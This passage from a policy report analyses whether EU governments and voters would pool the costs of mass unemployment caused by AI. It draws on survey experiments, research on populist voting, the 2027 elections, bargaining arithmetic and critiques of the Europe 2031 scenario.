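The researchers varied six features of the schemes at random. One scheme might pay 70% of a person's last wage for the first six months, raise everyone's taxes by 0.5% of income and let poor countries receive more than they paid in. Another might pay 40%, leave taxes unchanged and return to each country only what it had paid in. Because the combinations were random, the researchers could estimate how much each feature changed support on its own.

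Each respondent saw six schemes and on average supported 46% of them, from 37% in France to 54% in Estonia. Only 13% rejected or were neutral about all six. Vandenbroucke and Nicoli, two of the researchers, conclude that only a relatively small part of the population opposes the idea outright. But only 22% supported four or more, so most people's support depended on the details.

| Feature | Compared with | Effect on support |
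|---|---|---|
| Benefit of 70% of the last wage | 40% | +12 points |
| Unemployed people must accept a suitable job | No condition | +7.5 points |
| Countries must offer training to all their unemployed | No condition | +7 points |
| Everyone pays 0.5% of income in extra tax | No tax increase | about −6 points |
| Only the rich pay extra, 1% of income | No tax increase | a smaller fall |
| Countries can receive more than they pay in | No long-run transfers | a very small rise |

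The result in the last row surprised the researchers, who had expected people to reject long-run transfers. That result is an average, and countries were split. Hungarians, Poles, Estonians, Italians and Spaniards were more likely to support a scheme if poor countries gained from it, while the Dutch were less likely to. Danes were less likely to support a scheme if any country could take out more than it had paid in.

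Burgoon and colleagues then estimated how whole packages would do in a vote. The most popular realistic package paid 70% of wages, taxed the rich, sent money from rich countries to poor ones and attached both conditions. In the table, the lower figure counts neutral people as opponents and the higher one excludes them.

| | Most popular realistic package | Average of all packages |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 countries | about 60% to nearly 80% | 46% to 64% |
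| Denmark | 57% to 75% | 41% to 55% |
| Netherlands | 58% to 77% | 42% to 57% |

Even the Danes and the Dutch, who disliked transfers, supported a package that included them. Without the two conditions, support for the same package across all countries fell to between 45% and 62%. In France and Finland, the lower estimate stayed just under 50% even with the conditions.

A 0.5% tax like the one in the experiment would raise roughly €40 billion a year across the EU from labor income alone. If the 11 million people in the 5-point reference shock had each earned €30,000, paying them 70% of their wages for six months would cost about €115 billion, or just under €40 billion a year over three years. The tax could therefore pay for the benefit respondents were judging, but that benefit is only about a third of what the shock would cost governments over those three years. The responses also don't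 show whether voters would support helping people whose jobs had still not come back after six months.

### Which crises people think deserve help

Björn Bremer, Philipp Genschel and Markus Jachtenfuchs, whose work Burgoon and colleagues cite, found that Europeans were most willing to help other countries after natural disasters, less willing to help with unemployment, and least willing to help countries struggling with debt. Europeans were also particularly skeptical of giving the EU more power over debt and unemployment policy. They preferred measures taken in advance, such as training, to income payments afterwards.

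Voters could see an AI labor shock either as a natural disaster, like a flood, or as a debt problem. In its first year it would look more like a flood, because no government could have prevented it. If Italy then asked for help because its tax revenue had fallen and investors were charging it more to borrow, Dutch voters might see a debt problem. A scheme that paid out early and openly for lost jobs would therefore probably be more popular than a later rescue of the same government, even if both cost the same.

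Support also depends on how researchers put the question. Some earlier studies found much weaker support, but they often asked about one-sided payments from successful economies to countries in difficulty. Germans judging international bailouts were highly sensitive to the cost. The 2018 respondents were judging insurance that might help people in their own country.

Beetsma, Burgoon and colleagues ran a similar experiment in five countries during the pandemic, reported in *What Kind of EU Fiscal Capacity?* They asked about EU budget help after temporary or permanent economic shocks and found fairly substantial support in all five countries. Support was higher if the receiving country had to reduce its debt in normal times and spend the money on specific areas, especially health care and education. The permanent shocks are relevant here because many jobs lost to AI might not return.

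In 2018, people's average worry about technological change was 4.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 5.4 for globalization and 6.1 for migration. Those who worried more about technology wanted more generous schemes, and requiring the unemployed to look for work raised their support only about half as much as it did among people with no such worry. Their worry had no clear effect on their willingness to send money to other countries. People who worried more about migration wanted less generous schemes, and the job-search requirement raised their support more. They were also less willing to share across borders.

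A large AI shock would presumably increase the first kind of worry. The conditions that made a scheme popular in 2018 might then win fewer votes. Requiring people to accept any suitable job would make little sense if there were few such jobs. But if many displaced workers moved north to look for work, worry about migration could rise too.

The experiment has limits common to all such surveys. Burgoon and colleagues excluded about a fifth of respondents, who had failed an attention check or contradicted themselves, though including them gave very similar results. Respondents could not choose to fund the scheme by borrowing or by cutting other spending. Most importantly, they were not hearing a party campaign against the scheme by saying that the money would go to Greeks. Kuhn, Nicoli and Vandenbroucke (2020), in *Preferences for European unemployment insurance*, used the same survey and found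 that people's political identities affected which schemes they preferred, so such a campaign could probably change opinion a lot.

### How job losses change votes

Losing work to a machine, or living in an area where others have, tends to push voters towards the radical right. The most detailed European evidence is *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021), which studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015.

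The obvious way to measure people's exposure to robots is to look at their present jobs. But a man who would have worked in a car factory 20 years earlier may now be driving a van because robots took the factory jobs, and his present job would make him look unaffected. The researchers therefore estimated what work a similar person would probably have done before automation, and combined three things:

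exposure = pace of robot adoption × sum over occupations (chance of working in it × how easy it is to automate)

If someone had a 20% chance of doing assembly work that scores 0.9 for ease of automation, and an 80% chance of doing other work that averages 0.4, their weighted average score would be 0.5. Their exposure would be twice as high in a country adding robots twice as fast.

A country might also add robots for reasons that affect votes directly, such as an economic boom. In an earlier working paper, Anelli and the same co-authors dealt with this by predicting each country's robot adoption from adoption in other countries. This isolates the part of the change that comes from robots getting better and cheaper.

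More exposed people were more likely to support the radical right, even after Anelli and colleagues accounted for hostility to foreigners, fear of losing status, cultural traditionalism and globalization. The working paper suggests how this happens. Exposed people felt worse off, were less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and were less confident that they could influence politics.

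Colantone and Stanig had earlier found a similar effect from trade. They compared regions of 15 western European countries between 1988 and 2007 by how much their industries competed with Chinese imports. A typical difference in exposure (one standard deviation) raised the radical right's vote share by a little under two percentage points, when these parties averaged about 5%.

These studies compare more exposed voters with less exposed ones, so they cannot show how much automation changed a whole country's vote. A study of unemployment after 2008 is more useful here. Yann Algan, Sergei Guriev, Elias Papaioannou and Evgenia Passari compared more than 200 European regions and found that each extra percentage point of unemployment was associated with roughly one extra point of vote share for populist parties, and with lower trust in national and European institutions. To test whether unemployment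 was the cause, they used the fact that regions with many construction jobs before the crisis lost more work when building stopped.

At that rate, the 5-point shock would add about five points to the populist vote. If half the job losses fell on Italy, Spain and Greece, the increase there would be nearly ten points. This is a crude extrapolation, but five points is enough to decide many European elections.

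### Why office workers may react differently

The people most exposed to robots were mainly factory workers with less education, often in industrial towns where the radical right already had voters. AI threatens more graduates, women and people in big cities than robots did. On average, graduates are more favorable to the EU and less hostile to immigration than other voters. A 28-year-old Milan lawyer who cannot find work might blame employers or American technology companies before the EU.

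Southern Europe after 2010 is a partial precedent. In Spain, where many young graduates were out of work, the main new protest party was the left-wing Podemos, which won about a fifth of the vote in 2015. Greeks elected Syriza the same year. Neither party wanted to leave the euro, though Greece nearly left.

Early evidence on AI points the same way, though only weakly. *What is Work For?*, an October 2026 survey of workers in Denmark, India, the United Kingdom and the United States, finds that some groups of workers who think AI will replace them lean further left on the economy and towards redistribution. The effect was about an eighth of a standard deviation among people the survey classes as valuing work for its community. The survey asked only its British respondents about economic ideology, so this result includes no data from EU countries.

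IFOW, a British institute that studies the future of work, points out that the radical right gains mainly from people who fear losing status, while those already in hardship more often lose interest in politics. Millions of clerks and accountants could therefore change their vote while they still have jobs, and before unemployment figures give governments a reason to act. IFOW also warns that it is hard to measure how much risk people think they face.

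In an article from Bocconi University, Colantone finds some reason for optimism about automation. Import competition ruined whole industrial districts, but firms that adopt robots do well and, in principle, generate money that could compensate those who lose out. With AI, however, much of that money may leave Europe.

### Opinion on AI and the EU now

Most Europeans are both hopeful and uneasy about machines at work. In a 2012 EU survey, about 70% agreed that robots steal people's jobs, although most viewed robots positively. In a Eurobarometer survey published in February 2025, more than 60% viewed robots and AI at work positively, and over 70% thought they improved productivity. But 84% said AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and transparency. Both surveys were done before AI agents were common in offices.

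Parties have not yet formed clear camps on AI and jobs. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), which covers 33 parliaments, describes the politics as "emerging". Parties could therefore still persuade voters that AI job losses are a reason for more European solidarity, or that Brussels is to blame for them because it let American companies in.

The EU would enter a shock with more public trust than it had in the debt crisis. In Eurobarometer surveys, 31% of Europeans said they tended to trust the EU in 2013, 49% in early 2021 and 52% in spring 2025. The pandemic fund may explain part of the rise after 2020, but so could vaccines, the recovery and the war in Ukraine. The fall in trust after 2008 shows how quickly mass unemployment can reduce it.

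### The elections of 2027

France, Italy and Poland hold national elections in 2027, and EUmatrix's *EU '27-'29 Forecast* gives the hard right a realistic chance of entering or staying in government in each. It adds that governing coalitions in Germany and Romania are struggling while the hard-right opposition extends its lead. Estonia and Finland also elect parliaments that year, according to the European Committee of the Regions (2026). Lithuania's president, Gitanas Nausėda, warned in June that the elections could complicate the EU budget talks, Eunews reported.

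France matters most because it is a large contributor and already has trouble borrowing. It holds its presidential election on April 18, 2027, with a run-off on May 2. Marine Le Pen of the National Rally averaged 33.9% in first-round polls up to mid-November, ahead of the left-wing candidate Jean-Luc Mélenchon at 18.6%, according to Sondagio's *Sondage présidentielle 2027* (2026). That average assumes Édouard Philippe is the only centrist candidate. The New Indian Express' *French poll puts far-right leader Marine Le Pen ahead* (2026) reports that an unusually large poll of 13,060 people in September also put Le Pen first.

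The second place in the run-off is less certain. *Latest polls suggest far-right vs far-left final round* (Lilley, 2026) describes a possible contest between Le Pen and Mélenchon, but the pro-business candidate David Lisnard has since gained support.

Le Pen wants to cap France's net payment to the EU budget at €5 billion a year and expects a "trial of strength" with Brussels, according to EconoTimes' *Le Pen Would Cap France’s Net EU Budget Payment at €5 Billion* (2026). Boursorama's *À Bruxelles, Le Pen tente de peser sur le futur budget européen* (2026) reports that she also accuses the EU of trying to lock in its next budget before voters have had their say. Euronews' *No Ukraine aid and EU budget cuts* (2026) says her platform could bring Paris into conflict with Brussels.

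The cap may be less drastic than it sounds. Terra Nova, a progressive think tank that opposes Le Pen, calculates in *Le Rassemblement national et le budget européen* that France's net payment has averaged €4.8 billion since 2020, already below the limit. Le Pen says the cap would save €4.5 billion a year, which implies a present payment of about €9.5 billion. Terra Nova's figure is probably lower because it counts pandemic grants as money received. Once those grants end, the cap would start to bind, and a permanent unemployment fund that paid France less than it contributed would make the cap harder to meet.

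Her party has been readier to share costs when France would benefit. Its president, Jordan Bardella, suggested in November 2025 that the ECB buy French debt, though Terra Nova reports that the party has since shelved the idea. Le Pen has dropped her 2017 proposal to leave the euro, but in 2022 she wanted to put the French constitution above EU law. Mélenchon's 2022 program proposed disobeying EU rules that conflicted with it and asking the ECB to take over part of governments' debt. In a run-off between them, both candidates would have a record of challenging the authority of EU law.

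Hard-right parties elsewhere want different things from the EU. Giorgia Meloni's government in Italy wants it to spend more on farms and regions. In its 2025 program, Germany's AfD called for the country to leave the euro. In an AI shock, Meloni could campaign for European help and the AfD could campaign against it on the same grounds.

### Would visible help win support or lose it?

People who think EU help would strengthen the Union can cite evidence from regional funding. The economists Robert Gold and Jakob Lehr compared regions just poor enough to qualify for the EU's most generous funds with regions just above the limit. The money reduced the vote share of right-wing populist parties by roughly 15–20%.

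Withholding help can also turn voters against the EU. Thiemo Fetzer found that British voters who were more exposed to welfare cuts after 2010 moved further towards the anti-EU party UKIP. The British government had chosen those cuts itself, yet his results suggest that the United Kingdom might have voted to remain in the EU without them. If Italy had to cut benefits during mass unemployment because nobody would lend to it, Italian voters would have more reason to blame the EU than British voters did.

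EU aid does not reliably make voters loyal to the EU. Cornwall received more EU regional aid per person than any other part of England, yet about 57% of its voters chose to leave in the 2016 referendum.

In the countries that pay, the backlash has sometimes been quick. The Finns Party campaigned against the rescue of Portugal and rose from 4% of the vote in 2007 to 19% in 2011. Slovakia's government fell that year over a vote to enlarge the eurozone's rescue fund. Bernd Lucke, who later led the court case against the pandemic fund, helped found Germany's AfD in 2013 to oppose the euro rescues. But the party failed to enter parliament that year, and it grew much more after it shifted its focus to migration.

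The pandemic fund caused no comparable revolt. The AfD's share of the vote fell from 12.6% to 10.3% in the September 2021 election, fourteen months after Merkel agreed to the grants. The pandemic had hit Germans too, so they had less reason to see the fund as a reward for Italian mistakes, and nobody had yet asked them to pay anything.

On this evidence, voters in net-payer countries would accept paying more than their governments usually claim, at least at the start of a shock that visibly hurts workers there too. A reinsurance premium of 0.1% of national income would cost about €60 a year per German, less than many respondents accepted in 2018. The premium would be harder to defend after five years if most of the money had gone to the same few countries.

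Most respondents also preferred national governments to run the scheme, except in Spain and Poland. If national governments ran it, a claimant in Naples might never learn that the EU had paid part of the benefit, while any opposition party in the Netherlands could look up the Dutch premium. Governments could partly correct this by printing the EU's share on each benefit statement.

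## Whether governments would pool or defect

Voters in the net-payer countries might accept a modest premium, but their governments would still weigh the cost of helping against the consequences of refusing. In earlier crises they helped most when another country's trouble threatened to spread to them. In an AI labor shock, that threat would build more slowly than it did with a bond panic or a virus, and it might last much longer.

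### How an AI shock compares with earlier crises

| | Debt crisis, 2010–2015 | Asylum crisis, 2015–2016 | Pandemic, 2020–2021 | AI labor shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How evenly the harm falls | A few debtors, with most creditors spared | A few arrival and destination countries | Everyone, but some far more than others | Unknown in advance |
| Whether others blame the states in trouble | Heavily | Partly, for letting people travel on | Hardly | Hardly at first, more each year |
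| How long it lasts | About five years | About a year at its peak | About two years | Possibly for good |
| How fast it spreads across borders | In days, through bonds and banks | In days or weeks, as people travel | In weeks | Slowly through trade, then in days if investors stop lending |
| Whether governments can divide up the aid | Yes, as loans | Poorly, because people have to live somewhere | Yes, as loans and grants | Yes for money, poorly if the unemployed move |

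EPC, a Brussels think tank, argues that the pandemic encouraged solidarity because no single country had caused it and it affected all countries equally, while solidarity "barely emerged" in the 2010 debt crisis. The argument about blame is stronger than the one about equal harm. Spain's economy shrank about five times as much as Poland's in 2020, but governments still agreed on grants. The 2022 energy crisis also affected every member state, but governments mostly paid for it separately.

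The speed of a crisis may explain more. In 2010 and 2020 leaders knew that investors could stop lending to a member state within days, so waiting was dangerous. Job losses spread more slowly. If an Italian insurer dismisses its claims clerks, German exporters lose a few customers over the following year, and no minister in Berlin has to act that week. An AI shock would force a quick decision only once investors lost confidence in a large government. By then other countries would have had several years to find fault with how that government had handled the job losses.

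### What the theories of integration predict

Hooghe, Laffan and Marks (2019) point out in *Introduction to theory meets crisis collection* that the older theories of European integration were meant to explain how governments came to cooperate. These theories are less useful for explaining why governments refuse to cooperate, so researchers have added others.

Erik Jones, Daniel Kelemen and Sophie Meunier describe the EU as "failing forward". Governments agree on the least that all of them can accept, the incomplete arrangement breaks down in the next crisis, and they repair the part that broke. The euro is a good example, since it began without a rescue fund and still has no common deposit insurance. For an AI shock, the theory predicts a loan program that proves too small, followed by a larger one. The theory fits asylum policy badly, because after binding quotas failed, governments adopted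 a pact that lets each of them pay instead of taking in asylum seekers.

Another theory, postfunctionalism, holds that national identity can prevent cooperation even when it would be useful. Börzel and Risse draw on identity politics in *From the euro to the Schengen crises* to compare the debt crisis, which produced new EU institutions, with the asylum crisis, which did not. On this view, governments would share the cost of AI job losses as long as finance ministries handled the matter with little public attention. They would stop if parties made it a question of whether foreigners deserved the money.

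*Postfunctionalism reversed* (Genschel and Jachtenfuchs, 2021) shows that during the pandemic, governments closed their borders in the name of security while sharing fiscal risk in the name of solidarity. A government can therefore defect on one issue and pool on another during the same crisis. In an AI shock, Germany might guarantee loans to Italy while making it harder for unemployed Italians to claim benefits in Munich.

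The third theory concerns core state powers, such as taxation, welfare, policing and defense. It holds that governments let the EU write rules in these areas but resist giving it money and officials of its own. It predicts that governments would agree to cheap loans that leave national ministries in charge, but would strongly resist an EU tax or an EU benefits office. The theory fits SURE, which lent to national schemes, and governments' failure over 50 years to create a common unemployment fund. It also fits the pandemic grants, which mostly went through national treasuries.

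Core state powers are the best guide to what form help would take, but they do not explain how much governments would give. Schimmelfennig's *European Integration in Crisis* compares the debt and asylum crises and explains their different outcomes by how much countries depended on one another and how much EU institutions could do by themselves. No euro member could shield itself from a collapse of the currency, and the ECB had the means to prevent one. In the 2015 asylum crisis, a government could protect itself fairly well by closing a border. An AI shock would begin more like the asylum crisis, because Dutch unemployment depends little on Italian unemployment, but would become more like the debt crisis if it reached the bond market.

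Ferrara and Kriesi (2021), in *Crisis pressures and European integration*, argue that different combinations of pressure create four kinds of decision-making, and that explaining each requires a different mix of theories. If so, decision-making during an AI shock might need one explanation in the first year and another in the fourth.

### When helping pays for itself

Suppose a net payer could give €50 billion to support another country's unemployed. If it refuses, the other country's slump will cost it €15 billion in lost exports, bank losses and higher interest rates. The grant would prevent that damage, so its net cost would be €35 billion.

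A loan costs only what the borrower fails to repay. If there is a 20% chance of default, and the lender would then lose half its money, the expected loss is 10%, or €5 billion. The net payer comes out €10 billion ahead. In general:

net gain = avoided spillovers − expected loss rate × amount provided

The table shows the result for €50 billion, in billions of euros.

| Avoided spillovers | Loan, 5% expected loss | Loan, 10% | Loan, 30% | Loan, 50% | Grant |
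|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +2.5 | 0 | −10 | −20 | −45 |
| 15 | +12.5 | +10 | 0 | −10 | −35 |
| 30 | +27.5 | +25 | +15 | +5 | −20 |
| 60 | +57.5 | +55 | +45 | +35 | +10 |

If refusing to help would cost €15 billion in spillovers, a loan is worthwhile only if its expected loss is no more than 30%. A grant is worthwhile only if refusing would cost more than €50 billion.

Trade alone would rarely justify a grant. Germany sells Italy about €80 billion of goods a year. If Italian demand for them fell by a tenth for two years, German firms would lose about €16 billion in sales but less in income, because they would also buy fewer parts. Financial damage could be much larger. Funcas (2025), a Spanish research foundation, describes how falling French bond prices would weaken banks across Europe and make investors demand more interest from other governments. A net payer would therefore have more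 reason to rescue France than Greece, even if Greeks had lost more jobs.

This reasoning fits Germany's acceptance of common debt in 2020. In *The Berlin puzzle*, Waas and Rittberger (2023) attribute that decision partly to a wish to avoid the "common bad" of a large economic contraction.

Under a permanent shock, the borrower would need another €50 billion every year and become less likely to repay. If the expected loss on each new loan rose by 10 percentage points a year, the net payer would gain €10 billion in the first year and €5 billion in the second, break even in the third, and lose €5 billion in the fourth.

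A lender that had already lent €150 billion might still keep lending, because cutting off the borrower could raise the expected loss on that money from 40% to 70%, which would cost €45 billion. Offering easier terms would be cheaper, and Europe did this for Greece by postponing interest and giving it decades to repay. At an interest rate of 3%, a €50 billion loan repaid after 40 years without interest is worth about €15 billion today, so more than two-thirds of it is in effect a grant. In a long AI shock, governments that had refused to make grants might end up making them through loans like this.

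The example leaves out the other net payers. Suppose four of them would each suffer €15 billion of damage without a €50 billion grant. If they split the grant, each pays €12.5 billion and gains €2.5 billion. If one stays out, the other three pay €16.7 billion each and lose €1.7 billion, while the one that stayed out avoids €15 billion of damage without paying. Each of the four can therefore threaten to refuse and ask for a discount, much as the frugal governments did in 2020. Contributions fixed by a formula would make this harder.

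### Agreeing before anyone knows who will be hit

Insurance is easier for governments to agree on before they know who will need it. Suppose one of two equally rich countries is going to lose €40 billion, and each has an even chance of being the one. If they agree now to split the loss, each trades that risk for a certain loss of €20 billion, and on average neither subsidizes the other. If they wait until they know which country has lost the money, splitting the loss means the other country hands over €20 billion and gets nothing in return.

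Better forecasts would make the deal harder to reach. If Italy had an 80% chance of being hit and the Netherlands 20%, the Dutch could expect to pay €12 billion more than they received. Italy could offset that with a higher premium, but it would have to pay before any shock hit. Studies of job exposure still reach different conclusions about the Netherlands and Luxembourg, and one ranks Germany among the more vulnerable countries. Governments therefore know less now about which countries would need help than they will once jobs start to disappear.

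The history of unemployment reinsurance suggests that uncertainty about which countries will be hit may not be enough to make governments pool the risk. Nobody could say in 1975 or 2019 which country would have the next deep recession, and governments still did not agree on a scheme. Several net payers thought they knew who would draw the money, because the same countries tended to have high unemployment. AI weakens that assumption, since many of the exposed office jobs are in rich countries, but finance ministers would have to believe this before it made them more willing to pool.

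Governments would also have to believe that their partners would keep their commitments. A government elected in 2029 could ignore a declaration from 2027, but it could not easily take back money already in a fund or a guarantee that every parliament had ratified. The proposed crisis mechanism would provide such a guarantee for loans, if leaders agree on the budget.

### How governments might undercut one another

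Rich countries could begin with subsidies. Suppose a company has to choose whether to keep 1,000 office jobs in Leipzig or in Bucharest. If each unemployed person costs the state €26,000 a year in Germany and €8,500 in Romania, keeping the jobs would save Germany €78 million over three years and Romania about €26 million. Germany could offer the company three times as much as Romania and still save money, but the same number of Europeans would be out of work whichever country won. EU law restricts such aid, but the Commission loosened its limits in both 2020 and 2022, when governments demanded it.

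Tax competition would probably focus on AI companies. If a country that taxes profits at 15% attracted €10 billion of profits that other members would have taxed at 25%, it would gain €1.5 billion in revenue and the others would lose €2.5 billion. An EU law limits this competition by setting a minimum rate of 15% for large multinationals, but governments can still offer other inducements. Frederike Kaltheuner, an adviser to the AI Now Institute, expects American cloud companies to ask for tax breaks, looser environmental rules and guaranteed electricity before they build large data centers in Europe, as they already do in American states.

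Governments could also limit benefits for migrants from other member states, and EU law already allows some of this. The Court of Justice ruled in 2014 and 2015 that Germany could refuse certain benefits to EU citizens who had never worked there, or who had worked only briefly and been out of work for more than six months. But cutting benefits for an Italian who loses a job in Munich after two years would break EU law. In 2022 the Court also struck down Austria's attempt to pay less child benefit for children living in cheaper countries.

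Fiscal rules would be easier to break. France and Germany persuaded other ministers to suspend the deficit procedures against them in 2003, and two years later governments softened the rules. In 2016 ministers found that Spain and Portugal had done too little about their deficits but set both fines at zero. The EU has never fined a country for an excessive deficit. Breaches during an AI shock would therefore be familiar, and the Union could survive many of them. The bigger danger is that Germany or the Netherlands might refuse to guarantee loans for governments that ignored the limits.

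Separate deals between member states and the United States or China could do more lasting harm. In June 2026 Washington put export controls on two new AI models from Anthropic within days of their launch (Ballesteros and Lundblad, 2026, *Keeping Europe's Technological Choices Open*). Washington lifted the controls on July 1, but every European government could see that it might one day have to bargain for access. Grimm argues in *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* that governments might do better negotiating separately, because eastern members that depend on American troops could weaken a joint position. National governments also control the things an AI company cares about, such as permits, energy and taxes.

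That may be right for a country with something valuable to offer, such as the Netherlands, whose company ASML produces machines needed to make the most advanced chips. A country with less to offer might offer its vote in Brussels instead. In 2017, a year after a Chinese state company bought control of the port of Piraeus, Greece blocked an EU statement criticizing China's human rights record. A government that relied on Chinese credit to pay unemployment benefits would be under more pressure than Greece was.

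### Leaving the euro or the EU

Governments would be more likely to leave the euro gradually, under financial pressure, than by a calm decision. First a country loses access to loans, or the ECB limits credit to its banks. Savers move their money abroad, so the government closes the banks and restricts withdrawals. Greece reached this point in 2015 and Cyprus in 2013, but both kept the euro.

A state that had run out of euros would next pay pensions and public salaries with IOUs. California issued IOUs for two months in 2009 without leaving the dollar. Parliament could still redeem them if a loan arrived. The country would leave the euro if parliament made the IOUs legal tender and converted bank deposits, wages and domestic debts into the new currency.

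Foreign debts would be the main deterrent to leaving the euro. A government can convert contracts governed by its own law into a new currency, but its rescue loans and many corporate debts would still be in euros. If the new currency lost 30% of its value, a €100 billion debt would cost 143 billion in the new currency. In 2017 Mario Draghi, then ECB president, told members of the European Parliament that a departing country's central bank would also have to settle in full what it owed the ECB. Italy's central bank owed about €360 billion at the time.

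An AI shock would weaken the usual argument for devaluation, because a cheaper currency does little for workers who compete with software. If an AI agent cost a fifth of a clerk's wage before the devaluation, it would still cost less than a third of it afterwards, so few employers would hire the clerk back.

Creditor countries could leave too, as Germany's AfD has proposed. Germany would not face a run on its banks, because savers would expect a new mark to rise. But its exports would become more expensive, and the Bundesbank could lose money on its claims on the ECB, which have been around €1 trillion in recent years. If the euro fell by a fifth against the mark, the loss would be about €200 billion.

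Brexit shows what leaving the EU costs a country that already had its own currency. The United Kingdom voted to leave in June 2016 and left the single market at the end of 2020. It agreed to pay the EU roughly £30 billion in outstanding commitments. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that by 2025 British GDP was 6–8% lower than it would otherwise have been. Britain's fiscal watchdog puts the long-run loss of productivity lower, at 4%. Even 4% of GDP is more than ten times the country's previous annual net payments to the EU budget.

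A net payer might leave the EU over an unemployment fund that cost it a few tenths of a percent of GDP, even though leaving would cost it far more. Before the 2016 referendum, the British Treasury warned that leaving with a trade deal would cost about 6% of GDP, and 52% of voters still chose to leave. Limits on benefits for EU migrants were an issue in the campaign. The EU had agreed that February to let Britain restrict in-work benefits for new arrivals, but the concession did not persuade enough voters to stay.

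Brexit has probably made exit less attractive elsewhere. In 2019 the Sweden Democrats dropped their demand to leave, and Marine Le Pen no longer proposes giving up the euro. Parties that oppose the EU now mostly want to stay in and disobey or rewrite its rules. The other members can suspend a country's voting rights only after a unanimous decision, and they have no procedure for expelling it. The EU is therefore more likely to break down through long disobedience by members than through a series of departures.

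### The Europe 2031 scenario

The fictional scenario *Europe 2031* (2026) describes in detail how an AI shock might lead to such a breakdown. A small group of AI researchers, investors and think-tank staff wrote it and state that it is not a prediction. It spread quickly in Brussels, partly because the American export controls of June 2026 came within days of its release. Schaefer (2026) reports in *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* that the story had placed similar restrictions in 2029.

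In Europe 2031, the United States rations access to its best AI models, and European firms lose ground to American ones. Few European firms lay people off, but by early 2030 they have stopped hiring graduates. French social spending approaches its pandemic level, corporate tax revenue falls by 9%, and a tenth of the budget goes on debt. Rating agencies downgrade France, then Italy, Spain and Greece. Germany has too many problems at home to help. Chinese state-backed lenders offer credit to a Portuguese bank, the Greek government and a Spanish region.

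Then countries start to act separately. Slovakia ignores the Commission on everything but trade, Poland and the Baltic states move closer to Washington, and the Nordic countries form their own coalition. By February 2031, savers are taking money out of Italian and Greek banks faster than the ECB can replace it. When the main story ends a month later, no country has formally left the EU or the euro.

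The first steps are believable, because most researchers expect job losses in Europe to begin with a hiring freeze, and the French spread reached 1.75 points in October 2026 without an AI shock, close to its estimated 2011 peak of 1.9. The French figures need some care, because company taxes bring in less than 3% of French GDP. A 9% fall in them would cost under 0.3% of GDP, so most of the damage would have to come from benefit spending and lost taxes on work.

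In the scenario, debt costs pass 12% of the French budget. If "budget" means all public spending, which SWP, a Berlin research institute, puts at about 57% of GDP, that would be nearly 7% of GDP, about twice the interest bill that SWP warns of for 2030. If it means only the central government's budget, which is around a third of the total, debt costs would be lower than the bill SWP warns of.

The account of the ECB is less convincing. When someone moves €20,000 from Milan to Frankfurt, the Italian central bank can lend the Milan bank the same sum, provided the bank has acceptable collateral, and the ECB records the debt between the Italian and German central banks. The ECB can create as many euros as this takes, so it would not run out of money, but it could refuse to help for legal or political reasons, or because of its duty to control inflation. The New Zealand Initiative's *EU can't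 muddle through another monetary crisis* argues that in France's case the ECB "would almost certainly act", even though a challenge in Germany's Constitutional Court would follow at once.

The story also has very little pooling. Its chapters on 2030 and 2031 contain no rescue program from the eurozone's fund and no common borrowing for the unemployed. Germany's domestic crisis is supposed to explain this, but in 2020 all members had a crisis at home, and that helped them agree. A more persuasive version would show leaders trying to set up a common loan and failing. The closest the story comes is a 2029 vote on retaliating against Washington, which falls short of a qualified majority because the Netherlands, Ireland, Poland and the Baltic states fear the consequences. That fear is plausible in a trade conflict, but lending to Italy would not expose those countries to the same risk.

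Most critics have focused on the assumptions about AI. Kaltheuner lists several that must all hold: AI has to spread through the economy in years rather than decades, the leading models have to stay far ahead, and a country without them has to lose out badly. She notes that other developers have recently caught up with the best models in three to four months on average. If good models become cheap and interchangeable, Europe would depend less on a few American suppliers. That would address the fear of rationing, but cheap AI could still replace European office workers as easily as expensive AI could.

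Weiler (2026), in *Europe 2031*, objects that the story leaves its assumptions implicit. Von Thun, in *What Europe 2031 gets wrong*, argues that it overlooks Europe's power to restrict access to its large market. In the scenario, computing power is so scarce that American companies can easily sell elsewhere whatever Europe stops buying, so the strength of Von Thun's objection depends on how scarce computing power becomes.

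Critics also attack the proposed remedies, especially the plan to build data centers in Europe with American companies. Kaltheuner calculates that the proposed 55 gigawatts would use more electricity than Germany did in 2024. Daan Juijn, who co-wrote the scenario, replies in Schaefer's article that Europe could at least cut the power to data centers on its own soil. The proposal to copy Denmark's mix of easy dismissal and generous support is more relevant to national budgets. Von Thun complains that the state alone would then bear the cost. Danish-style rules would probably help firms adapt, but governments would have to pay sooner, including those such as Italy's that can least afford it.

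*Europe in 2035* (Crist and Zabel, 2026) describes four futures, including a more hopeful one called "Europe's Rise". In it, leaders give up national vetoes in several important areas in early 2027, pro-European parties win that year's elections, and a larger EU budget pays for defense, climate protection and digital infrastructure. Growth then strengthens support for the Union. The first steps look unlikely at present because the November budget summit failed and Le Pen leads the French polls.

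Another of their futures may be more relevant to an AI shock. In it, the threat from Russia unites European governments on defense, which they pay for by cutting social spending and largely abandoning regional aid. The EU survives and becomes more capable, but it would have little money left for the unemployed. The loans that governments have agreed on since 2022 suggest a slight move in this direction. Experts can also leave out the question of who pays. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), a long set of recommendations for governments and EU institutions, expressly excludes how to distribute the gains from AI.

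### Even and uneven shocks

If all members shared the cost of unemployment in proportion to national income, hardly any money would move between countries after an evenly spread shock. If half the job losses fell on Italy, Spain and Greece, the other members would pay part of those countries' costs. The responses in the table are judgments based on the bargaining example and on past crises.

| Shock | Likely response if spread evenly | Likely response if concentrated | Yearly transfer to the three countries under full sharing |
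|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | Each state pays for itself | Loans from existing funds | about €18bn |
| 5 points | Common loans, perhaps with a one-off grant fund | Conditional loans that become softer over time | about €45bn |
| 10 points | Larger loans and grants, with weaker guarantors | Grants, debt relief or a default | about €90bn |

If unemployment rose by 2 percentage points evenly across member states, the EU rate would return to roughly its 2017 level, and governments created no common fund then. Some might subsidize local employers, but few would see a reason to borrow together.

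The even 5-point shock most resembles the pandemic. German unemployment would rise to about 9%, so German voters could not see the problem as a failure of southern countries. Transfers between countries would roughly cancel out, so the frugal governments would have little to fear from them. Most governments would also want to suspend the deficit rules at the same time. Subsidies would be the main source of conflict, because every country would try to save its own firms and only some could afford to. Common loans would narrow that gap for countries that pay high interest on their own debt.

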